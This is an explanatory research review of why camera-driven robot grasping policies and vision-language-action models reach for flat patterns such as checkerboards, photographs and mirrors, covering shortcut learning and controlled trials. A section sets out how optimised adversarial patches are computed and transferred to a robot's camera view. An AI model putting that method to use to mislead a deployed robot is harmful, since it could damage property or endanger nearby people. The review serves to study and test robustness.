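# Visual patterns that mislead learned robot grasping policies

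## How a camera-driven robot decides where to grasp

A visuomotor policy is a neural network trained to turn camera images into robot movements. It often also takes the robot's joint positions and a written instruction as input. Robots use such policies to pick up, sort and assemble things. Some flat patterns, printed or projected, can make the arm reach towards them as if an object were there to grasp.

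In a hypothetical example, a robot is supposed to pick up a mug from a table, but it moves its gripper to the edge of a flat checkerboard beside the mug and closes it there. There is no known published trial with a checkerboard. The closest test is probably in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), where robots face reflections of blocks and cups.

### What goes in, what comes out, and how training links them

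Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel Code Policy*, give the usual formal statement. Leaving out an optional memory, it reads

$$\hat{a}_{t:t+H} = \pi_\theta(o_t, s_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the set of camera images at time $t$, $s_t$ is the robot's own state (the pose of the gripper and how far it is open), $\theta$ is the network's parameters, and the output is the next $H$ movements. The policy attacked in *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) is a typical current example. It receives a view of the whole scene, a view from the wrist, the arm's joint readings and an instruction, and it returns 32 movements of seven numbers each. In most systems of this kind, six of the seven numbers shift and turn the gripper and the last one opens or closes it.

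Most such policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through the task some dozens of times while the system records images, states and movements, and training then adjusts $\theta$ until the network reproduces the recorded movements. The method is known as behaviour cloning, and its loss is a plain sum over $N$ demonstrations of length $T_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_t^i, s_t^i),\; a_{t:t+H}^i\big)$$

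The term $\ell$ measures how far the predicted movement is from the demonstrated one. *How vulnerable is my policy?* (Patil, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual choices as squared error when movements are continuous numbers and cross-entropy when they come from a fixed set.

This loss compares predicted movements with demonstrated ones and has no term for the mug itself. Using any image cue that correlates with the right movement will therefore lower it, whether or not the cue has anything to do with what makes the object graspable. The sum also covers only images from the demonstrations. If the arm drifts into a view that no demonstration contains, training has not directly constrained the policy's output, and in plain behaviour cloning one small error tends to lead to a larger one.

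The other way to train is reinforcement learning. Here the robot, nearly always in simulation, tries movements and receives a numerical reward $r_t$ for progress, and training raises the expected total

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

with $\gamma$, a number slightly below one, giving later rewards less weight. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, attack a policy of this type. They trained it with PPO, a standard algorithm that keeps each update small, to bring a simulated gripper to a tomato soup can using only the image from a camera on the wrist. The reward depends on the real position of the can, which the network never receives directly. It still has to infer that position from pixels, and so it can still come to depend on the wrong ones.

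### The grasp-quality map

The oldest of the designs that matter here makes the choice of grasp explicit. A network gives every pixel of the image a score for how likely a grasp centred there is to succeed, and the robot goes to the pixel with the highest score. Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2018), in *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping*, built a small and influential version with about 62,000 parameters. It produces three images of the same size as its input: a quality map $Q$ with values from 0 to 1, a map of gripper angles and a map of gripper widths. The grasp is then

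$$(u^*, v^*) = \arg\max_{(u,v)} Q(u,v)$$

with the angle and the width read off at the same pixel. The camera's calibration turns that pixel into a point above the table.

The training labels were rather crude. People had drawn rectangles on photographs of objects to mark good grasps. Morrison and colleagues set $Q$ to 1 in the middle third of each rectangle and to 0 everywhere else, thereby treating every unmarked area as having no valid grasp.

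Newer systems add to this design. *MapleGrasp* (Bhat, Patel and colleagues, 2025) takes an instruction such as "grasp the red cup behind the yellow bowl", outlines the object that fits the words, and computes the quality map from the image features inside that outline. *VG-GP* (2026) uses an off-the-shelf quality-map network as its base policy, smooths the map, discards scores more than a few pixels outside the foreground object's silhouette, and sends the highest remaining peak to the arm as its command.

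Because the robot takes the highest-scoring point on the map, it always receives a grasp, even over an empty table, unless someone adds a threshold. Even a tiny difference in score decides the target. If the mug's handle scores 0.80 and the edge of the checkerboard scores 0.81, the gripper goes to the board. Smoothing removes stray single pixels, but not a long, evenly high ridge along a printed edge.

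How easily visual patterns can mislead such a system depends on its input. The 2018 network uses only depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance, so its input doesn't include the colours of a printed board. MapleGrasp and VG-GP use both colour and depth.

### From image straight to movement

An end-to-end policy turns each image directly into a movement, without a map, so the place where the gripper closes is the sum of many small movements. The policy in *World Models for General Surgical Grasping* (2024) is a simple example. At each step it takes one colour-and-depth image and picks one of nine commands, which shift the gripper by 2 millimetres, turn it by 10 degrees, or open or close its jaws. An attempt can take up to 300 steps. Lee and colleagues' policy works in much the same way, but it produces continuous movements instead of choosing from a fixed set.

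Errors are harder to diagnose in an end-to-end policy than in one that produces a quality map. With a quality map, an engineer can plot the scores and find the false peak on the board. An end-to-end policy produces only a series of small movements that ends in the wrong place, and the engineer has to work backwards from those movements to the part of the image responsible.

### Vision-language-action models

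A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a visuomotor policy that follows written instructions and is built on a pretrained vision-language model (a network that has already learned from large collections of images and text). It also goes from image to movement in one network, but it usually outputs a short sequence of movements, called a "chunk", instead of a single step. Developers hope that the pretraining carries over to new objects and new wording, but results are mixed. Bhat and colleagues note that fine-tuned VLAs often fail when someone moves the objects or adds similar-looking ones.

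VLAs produce action chunks in one of three ways, and an attacker has to work through whichever one the policy uses.

- **Tokens.** The designers cut the range of each number in a movement into bins, often 256 of them, and give every bin a token. The model then writes out a movement in the way a language model writes a sentence.
- **Diffusion.** The model starts from a chunk of pure random noise and cleans it up over $K$ steps. In each step a network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise still present, given the image, and the procedure subtracts some of it:

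$$a^{k-1} = \alpha\big(a^k - \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(a^k, k, o)\big) + \sigma z$$

Here $z$ is a small amount of fresh noise, and $\alpha$, $\gamma$ (unrelated to the discount above) and $\sigma$ are fixed settings.
- **Flow matching.** This also starts from noise, but the network outputs a velocity that moves the chunk toward a finished movement, usually in fewer steps. π0.5, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, uses this method.

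Many smaller policies without a language model also use diffusion. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) describes how the policy plans a long sequence of movements, the robot carries out only the first few, and the policy then plans again from a new image. Within each round of planning, all $K$ cleaning steps use the same image, so a misleading pattern in it affects every step.

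The field has started to move away from these designs. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra steers an arm directly from camera images, one small move at a time. Jiang and colleagues had a coding agent write ordinary programs that find objects by colour thresholds and template matching, with no neural network at run time. Those programs succeeded in 84.7% of trials on 15 real tasks, against 41.7% for π0.5. But nearly all published work on misleading patterns concerns trained networks.

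### Where the camera sits

A fixed camera views the table from a stand or from the robot's head. A pattern lying on the table keeps the same place, size and slant in its image throughout the attempt, except when the arm covers it. A wrist camera is mounted on the arm just behind the gripper, so everything in its image changes place, size and slant as the arm moves. According to Lee and colleagues, flat printed patterns work well against fixed cameras but much less well against wrist cameras, because a pattern seen at a steep angle looks like a thin, distorted strip. Many current policies use both views, but some do not, including OpenVLA, a popular open model with no wrist view.

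The gripper also takes up part of the wrist image, and some policies depend heavily on how it looks. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) reports a simulation test in which the images showed a different model of gripper while the gripper's mechanics stayed the same. π0.5 succeeded in 2 attempts out of 100 and another VLA, X-VLA, in none, though a third, GR00T, still succeeded in 72.

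A moving camera matters most when the robot keeps taking images as it moves. In open-loop operation, the robot takes one image, computes a grasp and carries it out without looking again. In closed-loop operation, each movement changes the next camera image, which the policy uses to choose the next movement. Morrison and colleagues compared the two on the same robot by adding artificial errors to its motor control. With the largest errors, open-loop grasping succeeded 38% of the time, while closed-loop grasping succeeded 68% of the time on awkward 3D-printed shapes and 73% on household objects. GPT-6 Astra's attempt to pick up scissors shows the same benefit. After one move, the near edge of the table came into the wrist camera's view, and the model inferred that it had confused forward and back and reversed direction.

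New images do not help if the target itself is wrong. Morrison and colleagues' controller follows whichever of the three highest peaks in each new map is closest to the previous target, to stop the arm from switching between equally good grasps. This is sensible for a real object, but it would hold the arm just as steadily to the edge of a checkerboard.

Policies that output chunks fall in between, because the robot moves without new visual guidance while it follows a chunk. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 predicts 30 steps at a time, which is two seconds of motion at 15 steps a second, although a robot often replaces a chunk before finishing it.

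### Adversarial examples and patches

The checkerboard is an unoptimised pattern, one that a person picks by hand or that turns up by chance. An optimised pattern is one whose pixels somebody has computed in order to change a policy's output. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where an adversarial example is an input altered or designed so that a trained network gives a wrong output. In the standard version the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an image $x$ with correct label $y$ so that the classifier $f$ errs, under a limit on how much any pixel may change:

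$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel's colour value. A common limit is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which lets each value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps, too little for most people to notice.

A robot policy has no label to get wrong, so the attacker works on the distance between movements. An untargeted attack looks for the $\delta$ that pushes the output as far as possible from a good movement $a$:

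$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \big\|\pi_\theta(o+\delta, s) - a\big\|^2$$

A targeted attack instead minimises the distance to a movement the attacker chooses, such as "always go left". Attackers usually solve either problem with projected gradient descent. They compute which way each pixel should change to help the attack, move every pixel a small step in that direction, cut the total change back to the limit, and repeat.

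Invisible changes of this sort require a hand inside the camera feed. An adversarial patch does not. Tom Brown and colleagues introduced it in 2017, for classifiers, and it trades one limit for another: the pixels may take any value, but only inside one visible region, which the attacker can print and place in the scene. If $M$ marks the pixels that the patch covers and $T$ shifts, turns and scales the patch $p$ into place, the policy receives

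$$o' = (1-M)\odot o + M\odot T(p)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker optimises $p$ over many random choices of $T$, so that it still works when the sheet lies a little crooked or the camera stands somewhere else. The patch in *One Patch, Many Policies* is a grid of 50 by 50 coloured cells on a square 25 centimetres wide, so each cell measures 5 millimetres. It is not a subtle object.

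To test how much optimising a patch adds, Chen and colleagues used a patch of plain random noise as a control, with 50 simulated attempts per condition. In a task with a can, the noise patch reduced one diffusion policy's success rate from 98% to 90%, while the optimised patch reduced it to 16%. For another policy, which had to hang up a tool, the noise patch reduced success from 86% to 12%, and the optimised patch reduced it to 2%. Some policies, then, fail when almost any unfamiliar patch is in view, so a successful attack on them is weak evidence that the optimisation mattered.

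### Access, transfer and how to count a success

Gradient attacks of this kind need the policy's parameters, or weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access. Patil and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable assumption because developers increasingly publish the weights of their robot policies. An attacker without the weights, who has only black-box access, can compute a pattern on a different policy, called a surrogate, and try it on the target. A pattern that also works on the target is said to transfer. Transfer matters a great deal for physical patterns because someone who leaves a printed sheet on a warehouse table will often not know which policy the robot runs.

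Researchers mostly report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the robot fails its task under attack. The stricter targeted rate counts only trials that end in the outcome the attacker chose. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the attack success rate is the share of episodes in which the gripper fails to reach the soup can, and the targeted rate is the share in which it goes to the attacker's object, a mustard bottle with an optimised surface. The two rates can differ widely because a robot that freezes or swings into empty space raises only the attack success rate. The targeted rate is limited to failures like the checkerboard case, in which the gripper goes to the pattern.

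Robots also often fail when nobody is attacking them. In Jiang and colleagues' real-world trials, π0.5 failed 58.3% of the time without an attack, so a 60% attack success rate against it would be almost no evidence that the attack worked. Lee and colleagues guard against this problem by starting all 500 episodes in each condition from positions where the policy can succeed without an attack. If a study has no such filter, its attack success rate means little unless it is compared with the failure rate without the attack.

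## Why a flat pattern can register as something to grasp

Suppose a policy is trained on fifty demonstrations recorded on a plain table, and in each one the object to pick up is the only thing in view with strong contrast. The policy can fit all fifty by sending the gripper to the area of highest contrast, without representing depth or whether two fingers would fit around the object. Contrast is then a shortcut feature, an image cue that predicted the right action in training but isn't what makes the action right. The shortcut fails when a checkerboard on the table has higher contrast than the object, because the policy sends the gripper to the flat pattern.

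### Shortcuts come from the training scenes

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, give a formal definition. They split whatever varies between scenes into task-relevant factors $u$, such as the object's position and the instruction, and irrelevant factors $v$, such as the camera's viewpoint and the background. The right action depends only on $u$. A policy has learned a shortcut if its output also depends on $v$, and training can produce one whenever $u$ and $v$ are correlated in the data. For a dataset that joins two equally large batches with no values of $u$ or $v$ in common, the strength of that correlation, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

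$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up how much $u$ and $v$ vary inside each batch, measured as entropy in bits. With one object position and one viewpoint per batch, $C$ is 0 and the correlation is complete, so the viewpoint alone gives away the position. With four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints per batch, $C$ is 8 and the correlation falls to a third.

Robot datasets have little variety of this kind. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open one, holds over a million episodes, but the episodes from each laboratory look much alike. Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task from a different part of the data.

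They also changed the training data to see whether the shortcut would go away. They fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the robot succeeded 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised that to 75%. This is good causal evidence that correlations in the data produce shortcuts, although it comes from one robot arm and a few objects. The kind of variety also matters. In simulation, going from 2 viewpoints to 10 while giving each task its own viewpoint cut another policy's success on new combinations to zero.

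*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) illustrates the same problem with a person teaching a robot to pick up a coffee cup that always happens to stand next to a bowl. "Go to the cup" and "go to the spot beside the bowl" then produce identical movements in every demonstration.

A simplified version of their algebra shows why more demonstrations don't help. Let $c$ and $b$ be the positions of the cup and the bowl along the table, each measured from its own average, and let the policy reach to

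$$\hat{a} = w_1 c + w_2 b$$

The teacher looks only at the cup, so the true weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. But $c = b$ in all the data, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, which track only the bowl. If training sets both weights to 0.5 and someone then moves the bowl 20 centimetres away, the gripper misses the cup by 10 centimetres.

In Dai and colleagues' remedy, the teacher sticks markers on the objects that matter and names them aloud, and the rest of the image is blanked out during training. In a test with ten volunteers and equal teaching time, robots trained this way succeeded in over 77% of trials, against about 40% for plain behaviour cloning. The two methods differed in several ways, so the test doesn't show how much of the gap was due to misleading clutter.

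This failure is usually called causal confusion, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019). The paper describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that learns to imitate the driver from images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings very well but is useless on the road.

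Ordinary testing misses a policy's reliance on a misleading correlation. De Haan and colleagues trained networks to play the video game Pong from demonstrations, some of which showed the player's previous action as a number in a corner of the screen. The networks trained with this number predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. Held-out demonstrations contain the same correlation as the training set, so they can't expose a policy that depends on it. Similarly, a grasping policy that finds objects by visual contrast would pass every test on the plain table. To distinguish a cause from a correlate, testers have to set the suspected cue themselves and see what changes.

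Contrast is harder to get rid of as a shortcut than the bowl or the brake light because it is more reliable. Real objects usually stand out from a table, so the correlation between contrast and objects holds in most scenes a robot will encounter.

### Edges, corners and textures

It is also an easy cue to learn, because the first layers of an image network already compute something close to it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, catalogued the first 1,056 units of an image classifier. In every vision network they had looked at, the first layer consisted mostly of colour-contrast detectors and edge filters, which respond to a boundary between light and dark at a particular angle. In InceptionV1's second layer, some units respond to an edge whichever side is dark. In the third, about a quarter of the units are line detectors, and the first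 corner detectors appear. A checkerboard is close to an ideal input for all of these.

Slightly deeper, the same network has fifteen units that respond where a finely patterned region meets a smooth one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports that they mainly feed the next layer's detectors for object boundaries. In photographs, these boundaries often separate a sharp, detailed object from a blurred background. But the units also respond where no object ends, for example at the text of a watermark. The rim of a printed board on a bare table is the sort of input they respond to. Similar units turned up in three other classifiers, about a third of the way through each.

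These are classifiers, and a robot policy might learn something else. But many policies start from a classifier's weights, including Dai and colleagues' policy and the one in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015), which was one of the first networks to go from camera image to motor command.

That policy is mainly of historical interest now, but it is unusually easy to analyse because it reduces each image to 32 points. Each of 32 learned filters gives a response $a_{ij}$ at every pixel. A step called a spatial softmax turns the responses into weights that add up to one, and the network keeps only the weighted average position:

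$$s_{ij}=\frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'j'}e^{a_{i'j'}}},\qquad (f_x,f_y)=\sum_{ij}s_{ij}\,(x_{ij},y_{ij})$$

The layers that drive the motors receive only those points from the image, along with the robot's own joint data. The points tended to settle on distinctive parts of objects, such as the corners of a shape-sorting cube.

The design relies on each feature occurring only once in the image, an assumption stated in the paper. A chessboard has 49 inner corners. If a filter tuned to the corner of the cube responds equally to the cube and all 49 board corners, and to nothing else, the average position is 98% of the way from the cube to the middle of the board. To keep it no more than halfway there, the cube's response must exceed each board corner's by at least $\ln 49$, or about 3.9.

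This calculation is hypothetical, but the real policy did have trouble with clutter. With distracting objects in view, its success rate at screwing on a bottle cap fell from 88.9% to 62.5%, though its success rate at hanging up a coat hanger stayed at 100%. The robot held the target object in its left hand during training, so the researchers had already covered that arm in cloth to keep the policy from using it as a shortcut to find the object.

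The other common explanation is that networks rely on texture. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed classifiers pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and the classifiers mostly chose the label that matched the texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the same tendency. On a scale where 1 means always choosing by shape, an ordinary network scored 0.34, and one trained on images that imitate the development of human sight scored 0.90. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that guiding training with language also makes a network rely more on shape, which may be relevant to VLAs.

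Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, disagree with this reading. They removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other, and concluded that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline. That reliance was much weaker in newer designs such as vision transformers, which most VLAs use. Networks for medical images relied more on colour and those for satellite images more on texture, so results from photo classifiers may not carry over to robots.

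The dispute matters less for the checkerboard, which has both a strong regular texture and many small pieces of outline. Even a network that relied on overall shape could have trouble, because a square board seen from above has the same outline as a box.

### A toy example

The following numbers are an invented illustration, not a measurement of any policy. Let brightness run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the table be an even grey of 0.5. A very simple grasp scorer slides two adjacent windows, $A$ and $B$, over the image and scores the place where they meet by how much their brightness variance differs:

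$$S = |\mathrm{Var}(A) - \mathrm{Var}(B)|$$

This score, the difference in variance between two windows, is a crude version of the units that respond where a busy texture meets a smooth one. A window several squares wide on the checkerboard holds half zeros and half ones, so every pixel is 0.5 away from the mean and the variance is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. A window on the table has a variance of 0. The score is therefore $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ when both windows are on the checkerboard, and $0.25 - 0 = 0.25$ when one is on the checkerboard and the other is on the table.

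If a softly shaded mug with a variance of 0.04 is on the same table, its outline scores 0.04. The edge of the board scores about six times as high, so a robot that moves to the highest score will go to the board instead of the mug.

The effect depends on the size of the squares. If the camera image is 224 pixels wide and shows one metre of table, each pixel covers about 4.5 millimetres. Squares much smaller than that blur to the same grey as the table, so the variance is 0 and the board doesn't attract grasps. Larger squares gradually blur less. When black appears as 0.3 and white as 0.7, the variance is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and the board only scores the same as the mug.

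A "checkerboard edge" can mean either the outer border or the lines between squares, and different scorers prefer different ones. Compare the variance scorer with a plain edge detector, which takes the difference in average brightness between two windows smaller than a square:

| Place in the image | Difference in brightness | Difference in variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bare table | 0 | 0 |
| Line between two squares | 1 | 0 |
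| Outer border of the board | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Outline of the mug | about 0.2 | 0.04 |

The edge detector responds more strongly to the inner lines, where black meets white, than to the border, where black or white meets grey, so it would send the gripper to a more or less arbitrary line inside the board. The variance scorer would send it to the rim, and a network that averages positions, like the one from 2015, would send it towards the middle. Where a gripper closes on a board is therefore a clue to the kind of feature the policy responded to.

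The clue is imperfect because the variance scorer ranks windows differently depending on the camera's distance. When the camera is close enough that a single square fills a window, a window across an inner line has a variance of 0.25, and its neighbour inside one square has a variance of 0. The inner lines then score as high as the border.

### What VLAs respond to

A trained VLA is much more complicated than this scorer, and the evidence fits the contrast story only in part.

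What the camera sees does seem to count for more than the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) treats a VLA's choice of action $a$, given an image $o$ and an instruction $l$, as a product of two factors:

$$P(a \mid o, l) \propto P(a \mid o)\,P(l \mid a, o)$$

The policy's choice of action depends on what the scene alone suggests and on how well the instruction fits the action. If each training scene came with only a few tasks, the scene can outweigh the instruction. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced instructions with an empty string. On simulated tasks in which the scene reveals the goal, π0.5 succeeded 77.0% of the time without an instruction and 77.4% with one. On tasks where several goals share one scene, removing the instruction cut X-VLA's success rate from 94% to 10%. An instruction that names the mug therefore does little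 to protect against a misleading board in scenes where the policy barely uses the instruction.

This leaves open which part of the image matters, but location is a strong candidate. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, to pick up whichever of five objects the instruction named. It succeeded 90% of the time when each object was always within a few centimetres of its usual spot, but only 2% of the time when objects could be anywhere on the table, even after 100,000 demonstrations. In another test, they kept the usual spots but withheld some pairings of object and spot from training. The policy succeeded on 44% of trials with pairings from the training data and 0% with the withheld ones.

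These are controlled changes to the scene, so they show that location affects what the policy does. They are also evidence against the idea that VLAs simply reach for high-contrast areas. A policy that did so should still have reached one of the five objects when they were scattered at random, but SmolVLA grasped anything in only 12% of those trials. Most of its failures were smooth grasps at seemingly arbitrary places. If a policy like this closed its gripper on a checkerboard, it might have done so only because the board was lying where an object usually does.

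Grant and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by recording a policy's internal activations during one task and substituting them while the robot attempted another. The arm's path then resembled the first task's path more than the second's in 99.8% of episodes for X-VLA and 99.6% for π0.5, but only 57.0% for GR00T. They take this to mean that the policies store movements tied to fixed coordinates. The experiment shows that the activations cause the movement, but it is weaker evidence that the movement is tied to fixed coordinates, because the recorded activations presumably also encode where the objects were in the first scene. A policy that located objects by their edges would also have moved to the old positions.

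In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied correlational and causal methods to the same models. Their attention maps show which image patches a model weights most while it produces a movement. The top patch lay on the robot or a relevant object about 96% of the time for OpenVLA and about 63% for π0.5. An attacker optimising a texture can use such maps as a guide, but they are only correlational, since a patch can receive a lot of weight without changing the movement. The study's comparisons of internal image and text representations, which measure how similar the two are, are also only correlational.

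Shi and colleagues ran causal tests that changed the input or cut connections. Painting background over the target object lowered π0.5's success by 76 percentage points on average. The same change lowered OpenVLA's success by 48 points, and removing the robot from the image lowered it by 69. Hiding the background also hurt every model they tested. When they stopped π0.5 from using the image while it generated movements, its success on long tasks fell from 93.5% to zero. They warn against treating these forced failures as equivalent to natural ones. Painting over a mug also removes its edges, colour, shape and position at once, so the test can't show which of them the policy needed.

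Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) intervened more precisely in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They first named each feature by what it correlated with, such as "arm going down next", and then held the feature at a high value while the robot ran. For 12 of 14 motion concepts in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in which the robot moved as named from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Random features of equal strength had no such effect.

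It isn't settled how general such features are. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which at most one feature in ten was general and the rest were tied to a few episodes or scenes, but they attribute that result to how the earlier work averaged its data. The features they steered represent movements. The equivalent test for the checkerboard would be to find a feature that is active at high-contrast borders, increase its activation over an empty patch of table, and see whether the arm goes there.

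### Telling an edge cue from unfamiliarity

A robot may fail next to a checkerboard because the board is unlike anything in its training, rather than because edges attract the gripper. Unfamiliarity can be enough to make a policy fail, as with Chen and colleagues' patch of random noise. The robot's movements can help separate the two explanations. If edges attract the gripper, it should close on the board and follow it to a new position. An unfamiliar board would also cause a wrong movement, but the gripper would have no particular reason to end up at the board.

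A fair test would therefore record where the gripper closes, and would move the sheet between trials to rule out a habitual location. It could borrow Burgert and colleagues' method of removing one cue at a time, using sheets of equal size:

- an ordinary checkerboard
- the same board with its outer squares fading gradually into the colour of the table, which keeps the inner lines but removes the sharp border
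- a faint board with squares of 0.4 and 0.6, whose variance of 0.01 is below the toy mug's 0.04
- a plain sheet in a colour that never occurred in training.

The plain sheet is the control for unfamiliarity. The experimenter could choose its colour so that the sheet's features in the policy's image encoder lie as far from those of the nearest training image as the checkerboard's do. If unfamiliarity is to blame, the plain sheet should then do about as much harm as the checkerboard. If the policy is responding to edges, it should attempt many grasps on the first sheet and few on the faint one or the plain one. The faded board would separate attraction to the border from attraction to the inner lines. A photograph or mirror image of a mug would be a poor choice of sheet, because it has the mug's outline and shading as well as its contrast.

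The stronger version changes the training data. Two policies would learn from the same demonstrations, except that one set includes striped and dotted sheets that nobody picks up, and the other includes the same number of pale, plain sheets. Neither set contains a checkerboard. If only the first policy stops reaching for the checkerboard in testing, a learned reliance on contrast likely explains the reaching. The stripes would probably also make the checkerboard slightly less unfamiliar, so experimenters would need to measure its distance to the nearest training image for both policies. No published study appears to have run either version.

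## Trials with checkerboards, photographs, mirrors and clutter

The checkerboard beside the mug is only an illustration, and no known trial has tested it. The case for taking it seriously rests on related trials with patterned cloths, a photograph, mirrors and ordinary clutter, none of which had been optimised to mislead a robot. Most of these trials report a fall in the success rate, which could come from near misses at the target object as well as from grasps at the distraction.

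The pattern most like a checkerboard in recent work is a set of black and white stripes. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how repeated patterns interfere with software that estimates the distance from a camera to an object, causing a vehicle or robot to misjudge how far away an obstacle is. This error differs from the one in the checkerboard example because a grasping robot that misjudged distance could still reach for the right object, but too far or not far enough.

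### Plain and patterned cloths

The closest test of a flat pattern comes from the controls in an attack study. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) laid a tablecloth of 60 by 40 centimetres in the workspace of a simulated robot. They were mainly interested in an optimised cloth, but they also tested a plain light-grey one and three with random patterns to measure how much harm any cloth would do. The simulated arm could pass through the cloth, so any loss of success had to come from its effect on the camera images.

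Two VLAs, π0 and π0.5, each attempted 40 tasks from ten starting states, which makes 400 attempts per policy for each cloth.

| Scene | π0 success (%) | π0.5 success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No cloth | 89.75 | 94.00 |
| Plain cloth | 75.75 | 92.75 |
| Random pattern (mean of three) | 56.00 | 86.42 |

The plain cloth barely changed π0.5's success rate but lowered π0's by 14 percentage points, mostly because of one group of long tasks, where success fell from 79% to 43%. The random patterns lowered π0's success rate by another 20 points and π0.5's by another 6. The plain cloth serves roughly the same purpose as the plain sheet in the test proposed above, so the extra loss comes from the pattern rather than the presence of a cloth. However, a patterned cloth may also just be less familiar than a plain one.

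A checkerboard could well do more harm than these patterns, which were fairly faint. Colour values in the random cloths differed from the plain grey by at most 64 out of 255, whereas a black square would differ by about 200.

Liu and colleagues compare the random cloths by success rate, which gives evidence that patterns disrupt a policy but not that they attract the gripper. A log of where the gripper closed might not have shown attraction either, because the cloth covered so much of the workspace that a gripper closing on it could have been reaching for the pattern or missing the object on top. A small patterned sheet off to one side would have been a better test of attraction.

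### A photograph on a screen

A photograph of an object is a more plausible false target than a random pattern. In *PointVLA*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried a photograph on a pair of real robot arms that pack laundry detergent from a moving conveyor belt. They replaced the detergent on the belt with a screen showing a photograph of it. The screen is easy to recognize from the side, but from the camera above the belt, the photograph looks very much like real detergent.

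Two VLAs that use only ordinary images, OpenVLA and DexVLA, tried to pick up the detergent in the photograph. DexVLA kept closing its gripper on nothing and trying again because each new image still showed detergent. The third policy, PointVLA, did not try to grasp the detergent in the photograph.

Comparing DexVLA with PointVLA is more informative because PointVLA is DexVLA with an added point cloud, a set of 3D positions that a depth camera measures on the surfaces in view. Five added blocks feed the point cloud into the part of the model that generates movements. OpenVLA's behaviour is harder to interpret because the model did poorly even with real detergent, completing at least one packing step in only 3 of 11 attempts, compared with 9 of 11 for both DexVLA and PointVLA.

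A grasp at the screen is better evidence that the photograph attracted the gripper than a lower success rate is, because there was no real detergent that the gripper could have narrowly missed. DexVLA may still have been reaching for the usual place, as SmolVLA did, since the detergent normally arrived on the same belt. If DexVLA also grasped at a blank screen, the photograph would have had little to do with it.

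Another test by Li and colleagues suggests why a policy can mistake a flat image for a solid object. The robots learned to pick up bread from a layer of foam 3 millimetres thick and then had to pick it up from a layer 52 millimetres thick. The image-only policies pushed down on the bread, trying to grasp it at the old height, while PointVLA adjusted. The image-only policies had apparently learned the height from the demonstrations instead of working it out from the image, so they had no way to detect that a picture of a bottle was flat and reject it.

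### Mirrors

A reflection is a harder case than a photograph because it moves when the object moves and shows the correct perspective to every camera. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* measures the effect of reflections in eight simulated tasks, including stacking blocks, folding clothes and inserting tubes. Each task has four versions: no mirror, one upright mirror near the edge of the table, two upright mirrors at right angles, and a tabletop with a mirror finish. The policies had no extra training for mirrors, and in the main trials they received no information about the mirrors.

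WALL-OSS is a VLA. VPP2 and Awomo-0.5 are world action models, which predict future camera images as well as movements. Rex-M1 Preview is another pretrained robot policy, and the fifth policy is GPT-6 Astra. The table shows success rates as percentages, based on 120 attempts per condition for the first four policies and 40 for Astra.

| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
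|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| VPP2 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

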